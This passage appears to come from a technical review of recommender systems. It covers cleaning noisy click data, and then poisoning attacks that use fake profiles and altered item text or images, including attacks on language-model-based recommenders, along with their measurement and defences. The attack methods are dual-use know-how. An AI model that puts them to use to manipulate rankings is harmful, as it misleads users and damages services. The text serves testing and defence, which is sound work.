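The gains are clear on Amazon-Book, smaller on Yelp, and almost absent on Adressa, which is by far the noisiest dataset. The method assumes that mistakes are a minority, but they make up 59% of the clicks in Adressa. The original version reported a large gain on Adressa, with the truncated loss raising NeuMF's Recall@3 from 0.109 to 0.142. In the extended version, NeuMF reaches 0.142 with the ordinary loss, so the earlier gain came from a weak baseline.

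The choice of model mattered more than the cleaning. On Amazon-Book and Yelp, CDAE without cleaning beat both other models with cleaning. CDAE also gained less from cleaning than NeuMF did, perhaps because training on corrupted rows already gives it some protection.

Wang, Feng and colleagues also checked which purchases the truncated loss discarded when they trained GMF on Amazon-Book. It discarded nearly half of the mistaken purchases, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were mistaken. They put this precision at about twice that of random discarding. However, 7% of all purchases count as mistaken, so random discarding would have a precision of about 7%.

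The truncated loss improved NeuMF's Recall@50 on Amazon-Book by 42%, while removing every mistaken purchase improved Recall@20 by only 11%. The different list lengths seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of the truncated loss's benefit probably comes from something other than removing mistaken purchases, such as less overfitting to hard examples of every kind.

### Agreement between models and learned weights

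DeCA (2022) compares the predictions of two models and treats an interaction as suspect if they disagree. It assumes that different models learn the same genuine preferences but fit mistakes in different ways. This method also has trouble with obscure items. Gabbolini and colleagues found that even two runs of the same model place such items near different neighbours, so the predictions of two different models may well disagree about Emma's documentary.

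Bilevel optimisation gives each interaction a weight $w_{ui}$ and learns the weights as well as the model. In general form:

$$\min_w\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{u,i} w_{ui}\,\ell_{ui}(\theta)$$

The inner problem trains the model parameters $\theta$ with the current weights. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does better on a second loss, such as the error on held-out interactions. BOD (2023) is the main example. According to *Efficient Content-based Recommendation Model Training via Noise-aware Coreset Selection* (2026), BOD learns the weights and the model at the same time. The outer loss needs careful choice. If it uses more clicks from the same service, people who were misled by a popular headline appear in both the training data and the outer loss, and the method learns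 to give their clicks high weights.

AutoDenoise, from *Automated Data Denoising for Recommendation* (2023), also learns which interactions to use. On a small MovieLens dataset, one version raised the Recall@20 of matrix factorization from 0.158 to 0.182, while the truncated loss raised it to 0.179. All the scores are multiples of 1/609, which suggests that there were 609 test users with one hidden film each, so the two methods would differ by only two users. With GRU4Rec, a model that predicts the next item in a sequence, the truncated loss lowered Recall@20 from 0.158 to 0.136.

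### Language models as judges

A language model has information that the interaction matrix lacks. *Unleashing the Power of Large Language Model for Denoising Recommendation* (2025), which introduced the LLaRD method, gives the example of an art lover who buys a gardening product. A loss-based method may treat the purchase as noise, while a language model may link the two interests.

Song, Chao and Liu (2025), in *Hard vs. Noise*, use a language model only for doubtful cases:

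1. A trained recommender picks recorded items with low scores and unrecorded items with high scores for each user.
2. GPT-4o rates each one as a high, medium or low match, first against a written profile of the user and then against items in the user's history that the recommender scores highly.
3. If both ratings are high, the item counts as a real interest. Otherwise it counts as noise.
4. The method corrects a second copy of the interaction graph accordingly, and trains the recommender to produce similar embeddings from both copies.

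An extra contrastive term that uses randomly removed links limits the damage from wrong ratings. The table shows Recall@20 with LightGCN. SimGCL is a contrastive method that does no cleaning. The times exclude calls to the language model.

| Method | Amazon-Books | Yelp | Steam (games) | Seconds per epoch, Amazon-Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.1415 | 0.1011 | 0.1317 | 1.0 |
| Truncated loss | 0.1499 | 0.1216 | 0.1376 | 1.2 |
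| SimGCL | 0.1681 | 0.1265 | 0.1373 | 3.1 |
| BOD | 0.1792 | 0.1355 | 0.1484 | 5.8 |
| LLaRD | 0.2028 | 0.1574 | 0.1631 | not reported |
| Song and colleagues | 0.2040 | 0.1594 | 0.1646 | 7.0 |

The new method scores 44% above plain LightGCN on Amazon-Books but only 0.6% above LLaRD. Cleaning is only one part of the method, which also uses text to choose better negative examples. Removing any one of four components lowered Recall@20 on Amazon-Books to between 0.177 and 0.185. Zeng and colleagues left BOD out of their own comparison on the grounds that its code may leak test data, so its scores should be treated with caution.

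Song and colleagues took the competing methods' settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for these datasets, and they did not compare against EASE or ItemKNN. The gains could be much smaller over well-tuned baselines, such as the BPR model that Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues (2024) tested in *Revisiting BPR*.

Language-model calls can be expensive. Checking ten items for each of a million users, with two ratings per item, requires 20 million judgements. Wang, Cui and colleagues describe a cheaper approach, RuleAgent, in which a language model searches for good cleaning rules instead of judging each interaction.

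Using a language model wouldn't necessarily keep Emma's documentary in the training data either. The items that the recommender scores highly for her are about crime and spies, which have no obvious connection with beekeeping, so the documentary would probably count as noise under the rule that both ratings must be high. A language model can recognise an unusual interest if it relates to a person's other interests, but people also have interests that are unrelated to the rest.

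### Rare tastes and new interests

The most serious objection to cleaning is that it removes minority tastes. Zeng and colleagues measure this with the ratio of the total training weight on popular items to that on obscure ones:

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\text{average weight of popular items} \times \text{their share of the 1s}}{\text{average weight of obscure items} \times \text{their share of the 1s}}$$

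They prove that if obscure items tend to have higher losses, any method that gives less weight to higher losses will raise the ratio of popular items' total weight to obscure items' total weight. Suppose popular items account for 80% of the recorded interactions (the 1s in the data). Without cleaning, the ratio is 4. If cleaning leaves popular items with an average weight of 0.9 and obscure ones with 0.7, it rises to 5.1.

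The condition held in an early snapshot of GMF on Yelp, where genuine interactions with obscure items had higher losses than mistaken ones. In longer tests on three datasets, cleaning often reduced the number of different items in people's lists. According to *Empowering Denoising Sequential Recommendation with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), methods for ordered histories can also remove a large proportion of rarely seen items as noise. New items are also at risk because every interest in them looks rare at first. The short-video service in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* treats a video as new if it is at most 24 hours old and has fewer than 50,000 views.

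A new interest looks much like a mistaken interaction. If Emma takes up beekeeping, the first few programmes she watches about it will not fit her history. Once the truncated loss drops them, they no longer affect training, so the model may never learn to expect her to watch more. Under this loss, the losses of mistaken interactions rose during training, and the losses of interactions from a new interest could rise too. A simple precaution is to exempt recent interactions from being dropped until the service knows whether the person returns to the subject.

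Wang, Feng and colleagues reply that cleaning involves a trade-off, since hard examples in noisy data can harm training more than they help it, and that $\epsilon_{\max}$ and $\beta$ control the balance. They also found that cleaning helped users with short histories as well as those with long ones. But users with short histories don't necessarily have unusual tastes, so this only partly answers the objection. Their extended version adds a better safeguard for services that have some ratings. It trains first on interactions that ratings confirm, and only then starts discarding interactions.

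*A Topology-Aware Positive Sample Set Construction and Feature Optimization Method* (2026) argues that cleaning rules depend on the dataset and leave too few positive examples. It instead keeps the interactions and moves each item's features closer to those of similar items. This may reduce the effect of a misclick, but it could also weaken the features that distinguish an unusual item.

Zeng and colleagues propose popularity-aware denoising (PAD), which cleans popular items more strongly than obscure ones:

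$$w_{ui} = (1-s_i) + s_i\,\hat{y}_{ui}^{\,\alpha}, \qquad s_i = \left(\frac{N_i}{N_{\max}}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $N_i$ is the item's interaction count and $N_{\max}$ is the highest count in the catalogue. They mostly use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. Suppose the most popular programme has 10,000 viewers, the dating show 6,400 and the beekeeping documentary 100. The documentary's weight rises from 0.63 to 0.96, while the dating show's rises only from 0.65 to 0.72.

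PAD separates the two because Emma's misclick happened to be on a popular programme. The idea is that people see popular items more often and so have more chances to click on them by mistake. If she had misclicked on an equally obscure programme, PAD would have protected that mistake too.

### Cleaning compared with a better model

Zeng and colleagues tested PAD and six earlier methods on three models, all trained with cross-entropy, the loss used above. The table shows Recall@50 for two of the models. DCF, from *Double Correction Framework for Denoising Recommendation*, relabels some suspect interactions as 0s. PLD compares each loss with the user's other losses, and UDT separates a user's willingness to interact from the action itself.

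| Method | GMF, Amazon-Book | GMF, Yelp | LightGCN, Amazon-Book | LightGCN, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.1222 | 0.0857 | 0.1766 | 0.1215 |
| Truncated loss | 0.1294 | 0.0885 | 0.1351 | 0.0989 |
| Reweighted loss | 0.1231 | 0.0868 | 0.1394 | 0.0932 |
| DeCA | 0.0874 | 0.0677 | 0.1372 | 0.0719 |
| DCF | 0.0895 | 0.0667 | 0.1411 | 0.0737 |
| PLD | 0.1222 | 0.0857 | 0.1731 | 0.1059 |
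| UDT | 0.0981 | 0.0816 | 0.1459 | 0.0945 |
| PAD | 0.1369 | 0.0971 | 0.1749 | 0.1140 |

PAD performs best with GMF, but every cleaning method lowers LightGCN's score on both datasets. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out noise by averaging over neighbours in the graph. Without cleaning, LightGCN also scores far higher than GMF does with any cleaning method.

Changing the training objective also helped more than cleaning the data. On Yelp, GMF scored 0.086 with cross-entropy and no cleaning. The best cleaning method raised this to 0.097, while switching to BPR without cleaning raised it to 0.104. With LightGCN and BPR, PAD made almost no difference, scoring 0.1382 compared with 0.1381 for no cleaning.

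In tests by Song and colleagues, however, the truncated loss improved LightGCN by 6% on Amazon-Books and 20% on Yelp, whereas in the table above it lowers LightGCN's scores by 23% and 19%. Song and colleagues' use of BPR doesn't explain the difference, because Zeng and colleagues found an even larger drop on Yelp with BPR. The datasets and settings differ, and neither group tuned all methods equally. To four decimal places, GMF's scores are the same with PLD as without cleaning, so PLD's settings may have had no effect there. Zeng and colleagues also didn't repeat their tests to measure chance variation.

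A service should therefore improve its model and objective before cleaning its data by loss. If it has reading times, returns or ratings, it should use those first, since they contain information about satisfaction that the interaction matrix lacks.

### Checking a cleaning method

An average score can hide harm to a minority of users. If cleaning improves accuracy by 5% for 90% of users and lowers it by 20% for the rest, the average still rises by about 2.5%, assuming all users start with the same accuracy. Reporting results by user group would reveal this, provided that the groups reflect taste as well as activity. Evaluators can group users by the share of obscure items in their histories, and separately by how much their recent choices differ from their older ones.

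Labelling a sample of deletions by hand shows what the method removes. Users are the best judges of their own interactions, because an outsider who sees only the history has the same difficulty with Emma's documentary as the language model does. If 10% of 200 randomly chosen deletions turn out to be mistaken interactions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a precision of 10% from one of 50%, but not from the 7% that random deletion would achieve on Amazon-Book. Obscure items need a separate sample, since errors there matter most. The simulated users in *ANCHOR* provide labels that are easier to obtain, but these cover only the kinds of mistake included in the simulation.

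The test set should use a different signal from the one that guides the cleaning. If a news service deletes clicks with short reading times and then tests only on clicks with long ones, the method will score better if it favours long articles. Testing on ratings or saved articles would avoid this. Validation data need the same care. Zeng and colleagues choose between versions of a model using the 80% of validation examples with the lowest losses, so their choice also depends on the assumption that high-loss examples are noisy.

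The comparison should also include a model trained after deleting the same number of interactions at random, with the deletions split between popular and obscure items in the same proportion. If this model improves as much as the one trained on cleaned data, the gain didn't come from finding mistakes.

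## Testing a recommender against fake users and altered items

Data cleaning targets accidental errors, whereas someone trying to manipulate a recommender chooses false data for its effect on the model. To measure the risk of manipulation, testers attack a copy of the system and compare its recommendations before and after the attack.

### Stating the threat

A test result holds only for the attacker the test assumes, so a tester should first write down the attacker's goal, means, knowledge and budget. For example, the attacker might be a seller who wants one little-known product in as many top-20 lists as possible, can register 500 accounts and buy 30 products with each, and can read public reviews but can't see the model.

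Most tests assume that the attacker wants to promote an item. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a push attack, and calls an attempt to keep an item out of people's lists a nuke attack. An attacker may also want to make recommendations worse in general, which makes users less satisfied with the service. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026) adds the goal of widening the difference in recommendation quality between groups of users, which could hurt a company's reputation or cause it legal trouble.

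Poisoning usually means adding fake accounts with invented histories, called profile injection or shilling. It can overlap with content manipulation, because a service that trains on reviews and photos also trains on those that fake or hijacked accounts post.

Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but define the last two differently. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) defines a grey-box attacker as one who has part of the training data but knows nothing about the model, and a black-box attacker as one who can only see the recommendations a few accounts receive. For Cheng and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its attack black-box although the attacker has part of the training data. Listing what the attacker has is safer than relying on the label.

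Researchers usually state the attack budget as a percentage of the user base, but an attacker pays for each account. Mao and colleagues point out that on a platform with a million users, 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500. In their test on MovieLens-1M, 0.05% was a single account.

### Why other people's recommendations change

Profile injection leaves real users' histories as they were. Their recommendations change because the model fits the same item features to real and fake accounts. Take matrix factorization with the weights of Hu and colleagues, which count one complete viewing 41 times as heavily as a 0. Suppose 1,000 crime fans all have the embedding 1 (a single number, for simplicity) and none of them has watched a certain new series. Ten fake accounts with the same embedding then record a viewing. With the user embeddings held fixed and the penalty ignored, the best embedding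 for the series is

$$q = \frac{41 \times 10}{41 \times 10 + 1{,}000} = 0.29$$

The predicted score rises from 0 to 0.29 for all 1,000 fans. If every cell had equal weight, it would rise only to 0.01. The confidence weights help the model learn from sparse records, but they also let a few false 1s outweigh many genuine 0s.

A score of 0.29 is still only what the series would get if ten of the real fans had watched it. A series that 300 of them had watched would score 0.95, so the promoted series may not reach anybody's top 20.

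In a linear autoencoder, fake accounts affect recommendations through the weights between items, as when ten of them moved the thriller above the western. Graph models average embeddings over several links, so a fake account can influence people who have no item in common with it.

Content manipulation doesn't require any accounts. A recommender that computes an item's features from its description uses the same features for every user, so one edit can change the item's score for all of them. Wang, Cui and colleagues consider recommenders that rely on text especially vulnerable for this reason, above all those that use language models. Poisoning takes effect when the service retrains its model, while an edited description takes effect when the service next computes the item's features or code.

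### Measuring manipulation

The main measure for promotion and demotion is the target item's exposure:

$$\text{Exposure@}K(i) = \frac{\text{number of real users with item } i \text{ in their top } K}{\text{number of real users}}$$

Many papers call this the hit rate, or HR@K, but that is also the name for how often a recommender finds held-out items. A high HR@20 can therefore mean a good recommender or a successful attack. Papers also differ in how they combine results for several targets. If five targets each reach a different 2% of users, the share of users who see at least one is 10%, but the average exposure per target is 2%.

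For an attack meant to degrade recommendations, the natural measure is the change in Recall or NDCG on real users' held-out items. For one meant to skew them, Wang and Ge use the difference between two groups' average scores:

$$\text{Gap} = \left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u \in G_1} F(u) - \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u \in G_2} F(u)\right|$$

where $F$ is an accuracy measure such as NDCG. The absolute value hides which group is ahead. In one of their tests, an attack reduced the gap from 0.09 to 0.06 (with NDCG multiplied by 100), but women now had the better recommendations instead of men. Reports should give both groups' scores along with the gap.

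It also helps to measure how much users' recommendation lists change, because accuracy can stay the same even when the lists don't. Zhang, Cao and colleagues give an example in which one user gains a hit after an attack and another loses one, so the hit rate is unchanged although both lists are different. The Jaccard index and rank-biased overlap both measure such changes, and rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list.

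### An attack that Recall misses

Suppose a service has 100,000 real users and an attacker adds 1,000 fake profiles, or 1% as many. The target item appears in the top 20 for 100 people before the attack and for 8,000 after retraining.

Each of the 7,900 additional lists lost one of its 20 items to make room for the new one. If the lost items were as likely to be hits as the rest, these lists, which are 7.9% of the total, lose a twentieth of their hits, or about 0.4% of all hits. The old and new versions of an affected list contain 21 distinct items between them and share 19.

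| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target exposure@20 | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Recall@20 | 0.2000 | 0.1992 |
| Average Jaccard index with the original lists | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The fall in Recall is less than half the standard error in Liang and colleagues' tests, which was about 0.002, so nobody would notice it. The average Jaccard index also barely changes. Only the target's exposure, now 80 times as high, reveals the attack. A service under a real attack wouldn't know which item to check, as a tester does, so it would have to track the exposure of every item.

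Published results follow a similar pattern. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues attacked two recommenders on news data, NDCG@20 fell by only 2.9% for matrix factorization and 2.5% for SASRec. Yet the new top recommendation came from outside the previous top 50 for 29% of users with matrix factorization and 39% with SASRec. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between training runs, which Gabbolini and colleagues found to be large. When Cheng and colleagues added fake users equal to 20% of the training users on MovieLens-1M, the average error of a neural model's predicted star ratings rose only from 0.691 to 0.706.

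### Running the test

1. Tune the model on clean data and train it several times with different starting values. This shows how much exposure and lists vary without an attack.
2. Draw the target items at random before seeing any results, with separate samples of popular and obscure items.
3. Add the fake profiles to the training data and retrain, or change the item's description and recompute its features, following the service's normal procedure.
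4. Measure exposure, accuracy and changes in lists for real users only.
5. Repeat the test with an equal number of added accounts that never touch the target, or with a harmless edit of the same size. The difference between the two results is the effect of the manipulation.

Libraries provide ready-made attacks for such tests, along with fixed datasets and settings. RecAD covers every step from generating fake data to filtering it and training the target model, and the tester can choose how much of the data the attacker sees. Cheng and colleagues object that RecAD is mainly for star ratings. They also note that ARLib, another library from 2023, converts attacks designed for ratings into attacks on implicit feedback, which may put those attacks at a disadvantage. Their own library, ShillingREC, handles both ratings and implicit feedback.

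### Matrix factorization and graph models

Cheng and colleagues trace research on these attacks back to 2002. Early methods used fixed rules to fill in fake star ratings. Such rules have little effect on current models when there are few fake users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tested fake users equal to 1% of the user base, each with as many interactions as an average real user. On MovieLens-1M, randomly filled profiles raised exposure only from 6.1% to 6.2% in WRMF, a form of matrix factorization with confidence weights.

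Attacks that optimise the fake profiles have a larger effect. The table shows the share of real users with at least one of five randomly chosen target items in their top 20 recommendations, without an attack and under the strongest attack tested.

| Model | MovieLens-1M | Gowalla | Amazon-Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.1% → 8.1% | 1.2% → 1.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% |
| Matrix factorization with BPR | 2.9% → 4.5% | 1.5% → 2.0% | 0.12% → 0.16% |
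| LightGCN | 4.2% → 6.6% | 1.0% → 2.1% | 0.16% → 0.21% |
| SGL | 1.7% → 2.4% | 1.0% → 1.9% | 0.21% → 0.25% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% → 2.4% | 1.1% → 1.6% | 0.16% → 0.25% |

Exposure rose in every case, and more than doubled for LightGCN on Gowalla, but the absolute changes are small. On Amazon-Book with WRMF, about 526 fake accounts got the targets recommended to roughly 26 more of the 52,643 users. Much of the difference between datasets comes from catalogue size, since five random items would appear in about 3%, 0.7% and 0.1% of randomly filled lists on the three datasets.

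The SimGCL result on MovieLens-1M is doubtful. Another table in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* gives SimGCL's exposure without an attack as 2.4% instead of 1.5%, a difference as large as the attack's apparent effect. The two tables give the same figures for the other four models.

No model is consistently the safest. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the contrastive training in SGL makes it more robust, but this depends on the attack. They measured exposure in the top 50 on MovieLens-1M, again with fake users at 20%. Under the AUSH attack, exposure rose from 0.8% to 45% for matrix factorization but only from 1.7% to 1.8% for SGL. Under the RevAdv attack, exposure fell slightly for matrix factorization and rose to 2.9% for SGL, the highest of the four models.

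### Autoencoders

Mao and colleagues tested Mult-VAE and ItemAE, an autoencoder that rebuilds each item's record of users, with much smaller shares of fake users. The table shows exposure in the top 20 within a chosen group of users, before and after an attack with 0.1% fake users.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% → 1.14% | 0% → 0.76% | 0% → 0.76% |
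| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01% → 0.73% | 0.01% → 0.11% | 0.05% → 0.78% |
| Steam (games) | 15 | 0% → 0.83% | 0% → 0.94% | 0% → 0.94% |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 | 5.4% → 6.5% | 5.8% → 6.2% | 6.4% → 6.7% |

The autoencoders were about as vulnerable as matrix factorization, except for ItemAE on the arts and crafts data. Mao and colleagues designed the fake profiles using WRMF, so the attack also worked on models it wasn't built for.

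Very few people are affected. All the scores on the books data are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of 1,050 users. Ten fake accounts would then have reached 12 people, an exposure of 1.14%. In a related test on the same data, exposure reached 0.36%, but the target book still ranked about 20,340th out of 20,679 on average.

The MovieLens-1M result for Mult-VAE could easily be due to chance. Without any attack, its exposure was 6.4% in one half of the experiment and 7.0% in the other, a bigger difference than the attack caused.

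None of these evaluations included EASE, which Hong and colleagues tested only with random false entries.

### Recommenders that read text and images

The largest effect was on a different kind of recommender, in which a language model combines users' histories with item text and images. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled some accounts and the content they posted, and who knew which public models the recommender was built on. Across four datasets, the targets' exposure in the top 20 averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.21 for the strongest competing attack. Accuracy stayed at a comparable level under the *VENOMREC* attack.

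Guan and colleagues report that fake interactions alone had limited effect on these models. They also found that changing only an item's text or only its images had limited effect, because the unaltered content tended to compensate for the altered content. This protection failed when both changed together, so testing each type of content separately would miss the most serious weakness.

The 0.73 can't be compared directly with the figures for other models, because exposure depends on how many items are ranked. If a model ranks only 100 candidates, a random item is in the top 20 for 20% of users. To interpret an exposure figure, readers therefore need the number of candidates and the exposure before the attack.

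This attack also works through training, so it doesn't show what happens when a seller rewrites a description after training has finished.

### Skewing results between groups

Wang and Ge added 180 fake profiles to the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, and 60 to the 587 users of a Last.fm music dataset. The scores are F1@50 multiplied by 100, where F1@50 combines Recall with the share of recommendations that are hits. NCF is a neural extension of matrix factorization.

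| Model and dataset | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens-1M | 3.00 → 3.14 | 2.91 → 2.91 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens-1M | 3.48 → 3.43 | 3.16 → 3.00 | 0.32 → 0.43 |
| NCF, Last.fm | 16.06 → 16.17 | 14.06 → 13.46 | 2.00 → 2.71 |
| LightGCN, Last.fm | 15.95 → 15.13 | 13.63 → 12.52 | 2.31 → 2.61 |

The gap almost tripled in the top row because men's recommendations improved, while women's stayed as accurate as before. On Last.fm, women's recommendations did become less accurate, but the attacker needed fake profiles equal to 10% of the user base. The tables give no standard errors, and with only 220 women in the Last.fm data, differences of this size may not be reliable.

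### Realism of the tests

Public datasets are far smaller than commercial services. An attack budget of 0.1% allows three fake accounts on MovieLens-1M, so the outcome depends heavily on those profiles. Studies also use many different datasets. Zhang, Cao and colleagues counted more than 50 in robustness research, nearly half of which appear in only one paper.

Testers can assume that an attacker knows too much or too little. Wang and Ge let the attacker see all or part of the training data because they consider services such as Amazon and YouTube open. Reviews are public, but clicks and viewing histories generally aren't. Conversely, a seller who watches a product's ranking for months may learn more than testers assume. A test can also understate the risk if its attack was designed for a different model from the one being tested. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, attacks designed against LightGCN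 worked very well on LightGCN but less well on matrix factorization. Low exposure may therefore reflect a poor guess about the model rather than robustness.

Tests of defences have a related weakness, since researchers often use well-known attacks. The main comparison of defences by Zhang, Cao and colleagues uses the bandwagon attack, a fixed-rule method from 2007 that fills fake profiles partly with popular items. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, a similar method barely changed exposure on MovieLens-1M, so resisting the bandwagon attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Researchers should also test defences against attackers who know about them and adapt.

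Evidence from deployed services is scarce. Wang, Ye and colleagues mention experiments that manipulated YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues cite press reports of a trade in fake YouTube views and of political manipulation on Facebook, but neither paper reports how many users received different recommendations as a result. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers also lack data on real fraudulent users and have to simulate them.

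Mao and colleagues say they didn't test their attack against registration checks, bot detection or fraud detection. Real services have such protections, so offline tests probably overstate what a given number of fake accounts can achieve. A company can get a more realistic estimate by running the test on a copy of its own system with those checks in place.

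## Defending against manipulation

A service can intervene at several stages before fake accounts and altered descriptions change what users see. It can make accounts harder to create, look for fake profiles before training, limit how much a few records can change the model, and check rankings before showing them.

### Controls on accounts

Making accounts more expensive to obtain limits how many an attacker can use. A service can require a verified phone number, limit the number of accounts per device, or exclude a new account's records from training for the first month. Unlike detectors, these controls don't depend on assumptions about what a fake history looks like. A waiting period also delays honest new users' influence on the model, but an autoencoder can still recommend items to them based on their own histories. Published tests rarely cover these controls because researchers usually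 add fake profiles directly to the training data.

### Detecting fake profiles

Early detectors calculate statistics for each profile. The survey *Robust Recommender System* lists several, including RDMA (rating deviation from mean agreement):

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{|R_i|}$$

where $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ rated, $\bar r_i$ the item's average rating and $|R_i|$ its number of ratings. If a fake account gives five stars to a film with 10 ratings and an average of 2, that film contributes 0.3 to the sum. Five stars for a film with 1,000 ratings and an average of 4 contribute only 0.001. The measure therefore picks out people who disagree with the consensus about obscure items, which also describes those items' honest fans. It doesn't work with clicks, because every recorded click is a 1 and so equals the average.

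Another statistic, DegSim, averages the correlation between a profile and its nearest neighbours. It helps detect profiles built from one template, which sometimes form their own clusters, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022). Attackers who optimise their profiles can avoid such patterns.

Newer detectors learn from labelled examples of fake users, which services seldom have. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a detector called GraphRfi on randomly filled profiles and tested it on both these and other kinds. With LightGCN on Gowalla, it lowered the average exposure of the target items in the top 50 from 0.23% to 0.10% under the random attack. Under the bandwagon attack, exposure was higher with the detector (0.71%) than without it (0.64%).

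Data cleaning can help an attacker. StDenoise, which removes interactions between users and items with dissimilar embeddings, lowered exposure under the random attack from 0.38% to 0.06% with LightGCN on Yelp. But under the Rev attack, which optimises the fake profiles, it raised exposure from 1.8% to 6.0%. This is probably because the optimised records fit the model well, so the filter keeps them and removes genuine but unusual ones.

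### Limiting the influence of a few records

A service can also make each record count for less. In the earlier example of the crime series, ten fake viewings with a weight of 41 each raised the fans' predicted score from 0 to 0.29. With a weight of 11, the score would rise only to 0.10. A series that 300 of the fans had watched would drop from 0.95 to 0.83, so items with many viewers lose little. But a new series with ten honest viewers would get the same 0.10 as the promoted one.

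The constant penalty in EASE has a similar effect. At $\lambda = 500$, the ten fake accounts that linked the heist film to the thriller produce a weight of about 0.02, compared with 0.57 for the earlier pair of films with 10,000 viewers each. The thriller still ranks above the western, whose weight is about 0.01. The penalty therefore protects the top of the list only if there are well-supported items to fill it.

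Other methods learn how much to trust each record. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists this approach among the ways to strengthen training. Certifiable training is meant to provide a formal guarantee under worst-case disturbances of a stated size.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for the most harmful small change to its own numbers. Xiangnan He and colleagues introduced the best-known version for recommenders, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), in 2018. It builds on the BPR loss, which compares an item $i$ that user $u$ chose with an item $j$ that the user did not:

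$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{uj})$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for all the embeddings and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. APR adds the same loss after the worst change $\Delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta)$$

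Finding the exact worst change would be slow, so APR treats the loss as a straight line near the current embeddings and takes one step in the direction in which it rises fastest:

$$\Delta \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\lVert\Gamma\rVert}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)}{\partial \Delta}$$

Suppose a viewer has watched the nature series but not the crime drama, and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

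| | Embedding | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | (0.90, 0.10) | (−0.22, +0.19) | (0.68, 0.29) |
| Nature series | (0.80, 0.30) | (−0.29, −0.03) | (0.51, 0.27) |
| Crime drama | (0.10, 0.90) | (+0.29, +0.03) | (0.39, 0.93) |

The change lowers the nature series' score from 0.75 to 0.43 and raises the crime drama's from 0.18 to 0.53, which reverses their order and increases the loss from 0.45 to 0.75. A random change of the same length would typically shift the difference between the two scores by only about 0.3, in either direction. The larger the embeddings, the less effect a random change has relative to the worst one. With 64 numbers in each embedding, it has about a fourteenth of the effect, which helps explain why random noise barely affected the autoencoder that Yuan and colleagues tested.

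The model then holds $\Delta$ fixed, updates the original embeddings to reduce both losses, and calculates a new $\Delta$ for the next step. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023), which introduced a variant called SharpCF, describes this as a game in which one player raises the loss and the other lowers it.

*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) summarises He and colleagues' results. Worst-case changes to the embeddings lowered the NDCG of matrix factorization by 26.3% when it was trained with Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) and by 2.9% with Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR). Without these changes, APR was about 11% more accurate than BPR.

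### Embedding changes and fake accounts

These results don't show that APR resists fake accounts. Fake profiles are already in the training data when APR starts, so it protects embeddings that the attacker has influenced. The loss also treats a fake user's viewing of the target item as a genuine choice, and APR trains the model to keep ranking that item highly for that user.

APR trains the model against changes that make its predictions as bad as possible, whereas an attacker promoting an item wants it to appear in more recommendation lists. An attack can do that with hardly any effect on accuracy, so the changes it causes may lie in directions that APR never trains against. Fake accounts can also move an obscure item's embedding much further than $\epsilon$, because the item has few genuine records to counteract them.

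APR has had mixed results in tests. With matrix factorization on Yelp, it lowered the target items' exposure under all four attacks that Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried. On MIND, a news dataset, it lowered exposure from 0.17% to 0.07% under the bandwagon attack but raised it from 0.03% to 0.08% under the random attack.

One defense against poisoning is to simulate it. In 2021, Chenwang Wu and colleagues used adversarial poisoning training, which adds artificial users to the training data. These users' histories are chosen to reduce the model's error, which counteracts the influence of hostile users.

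### Adjusting the change for each user

Other methods keep APR's embedding changes but vary their size between users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues checked at ten points during training which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never did, and most of the affected users moved in and out of this group several times. Users whose histories the model fitted well were affected more often, probably because a model that fits a user closely also learns false associations involving the items they chose.

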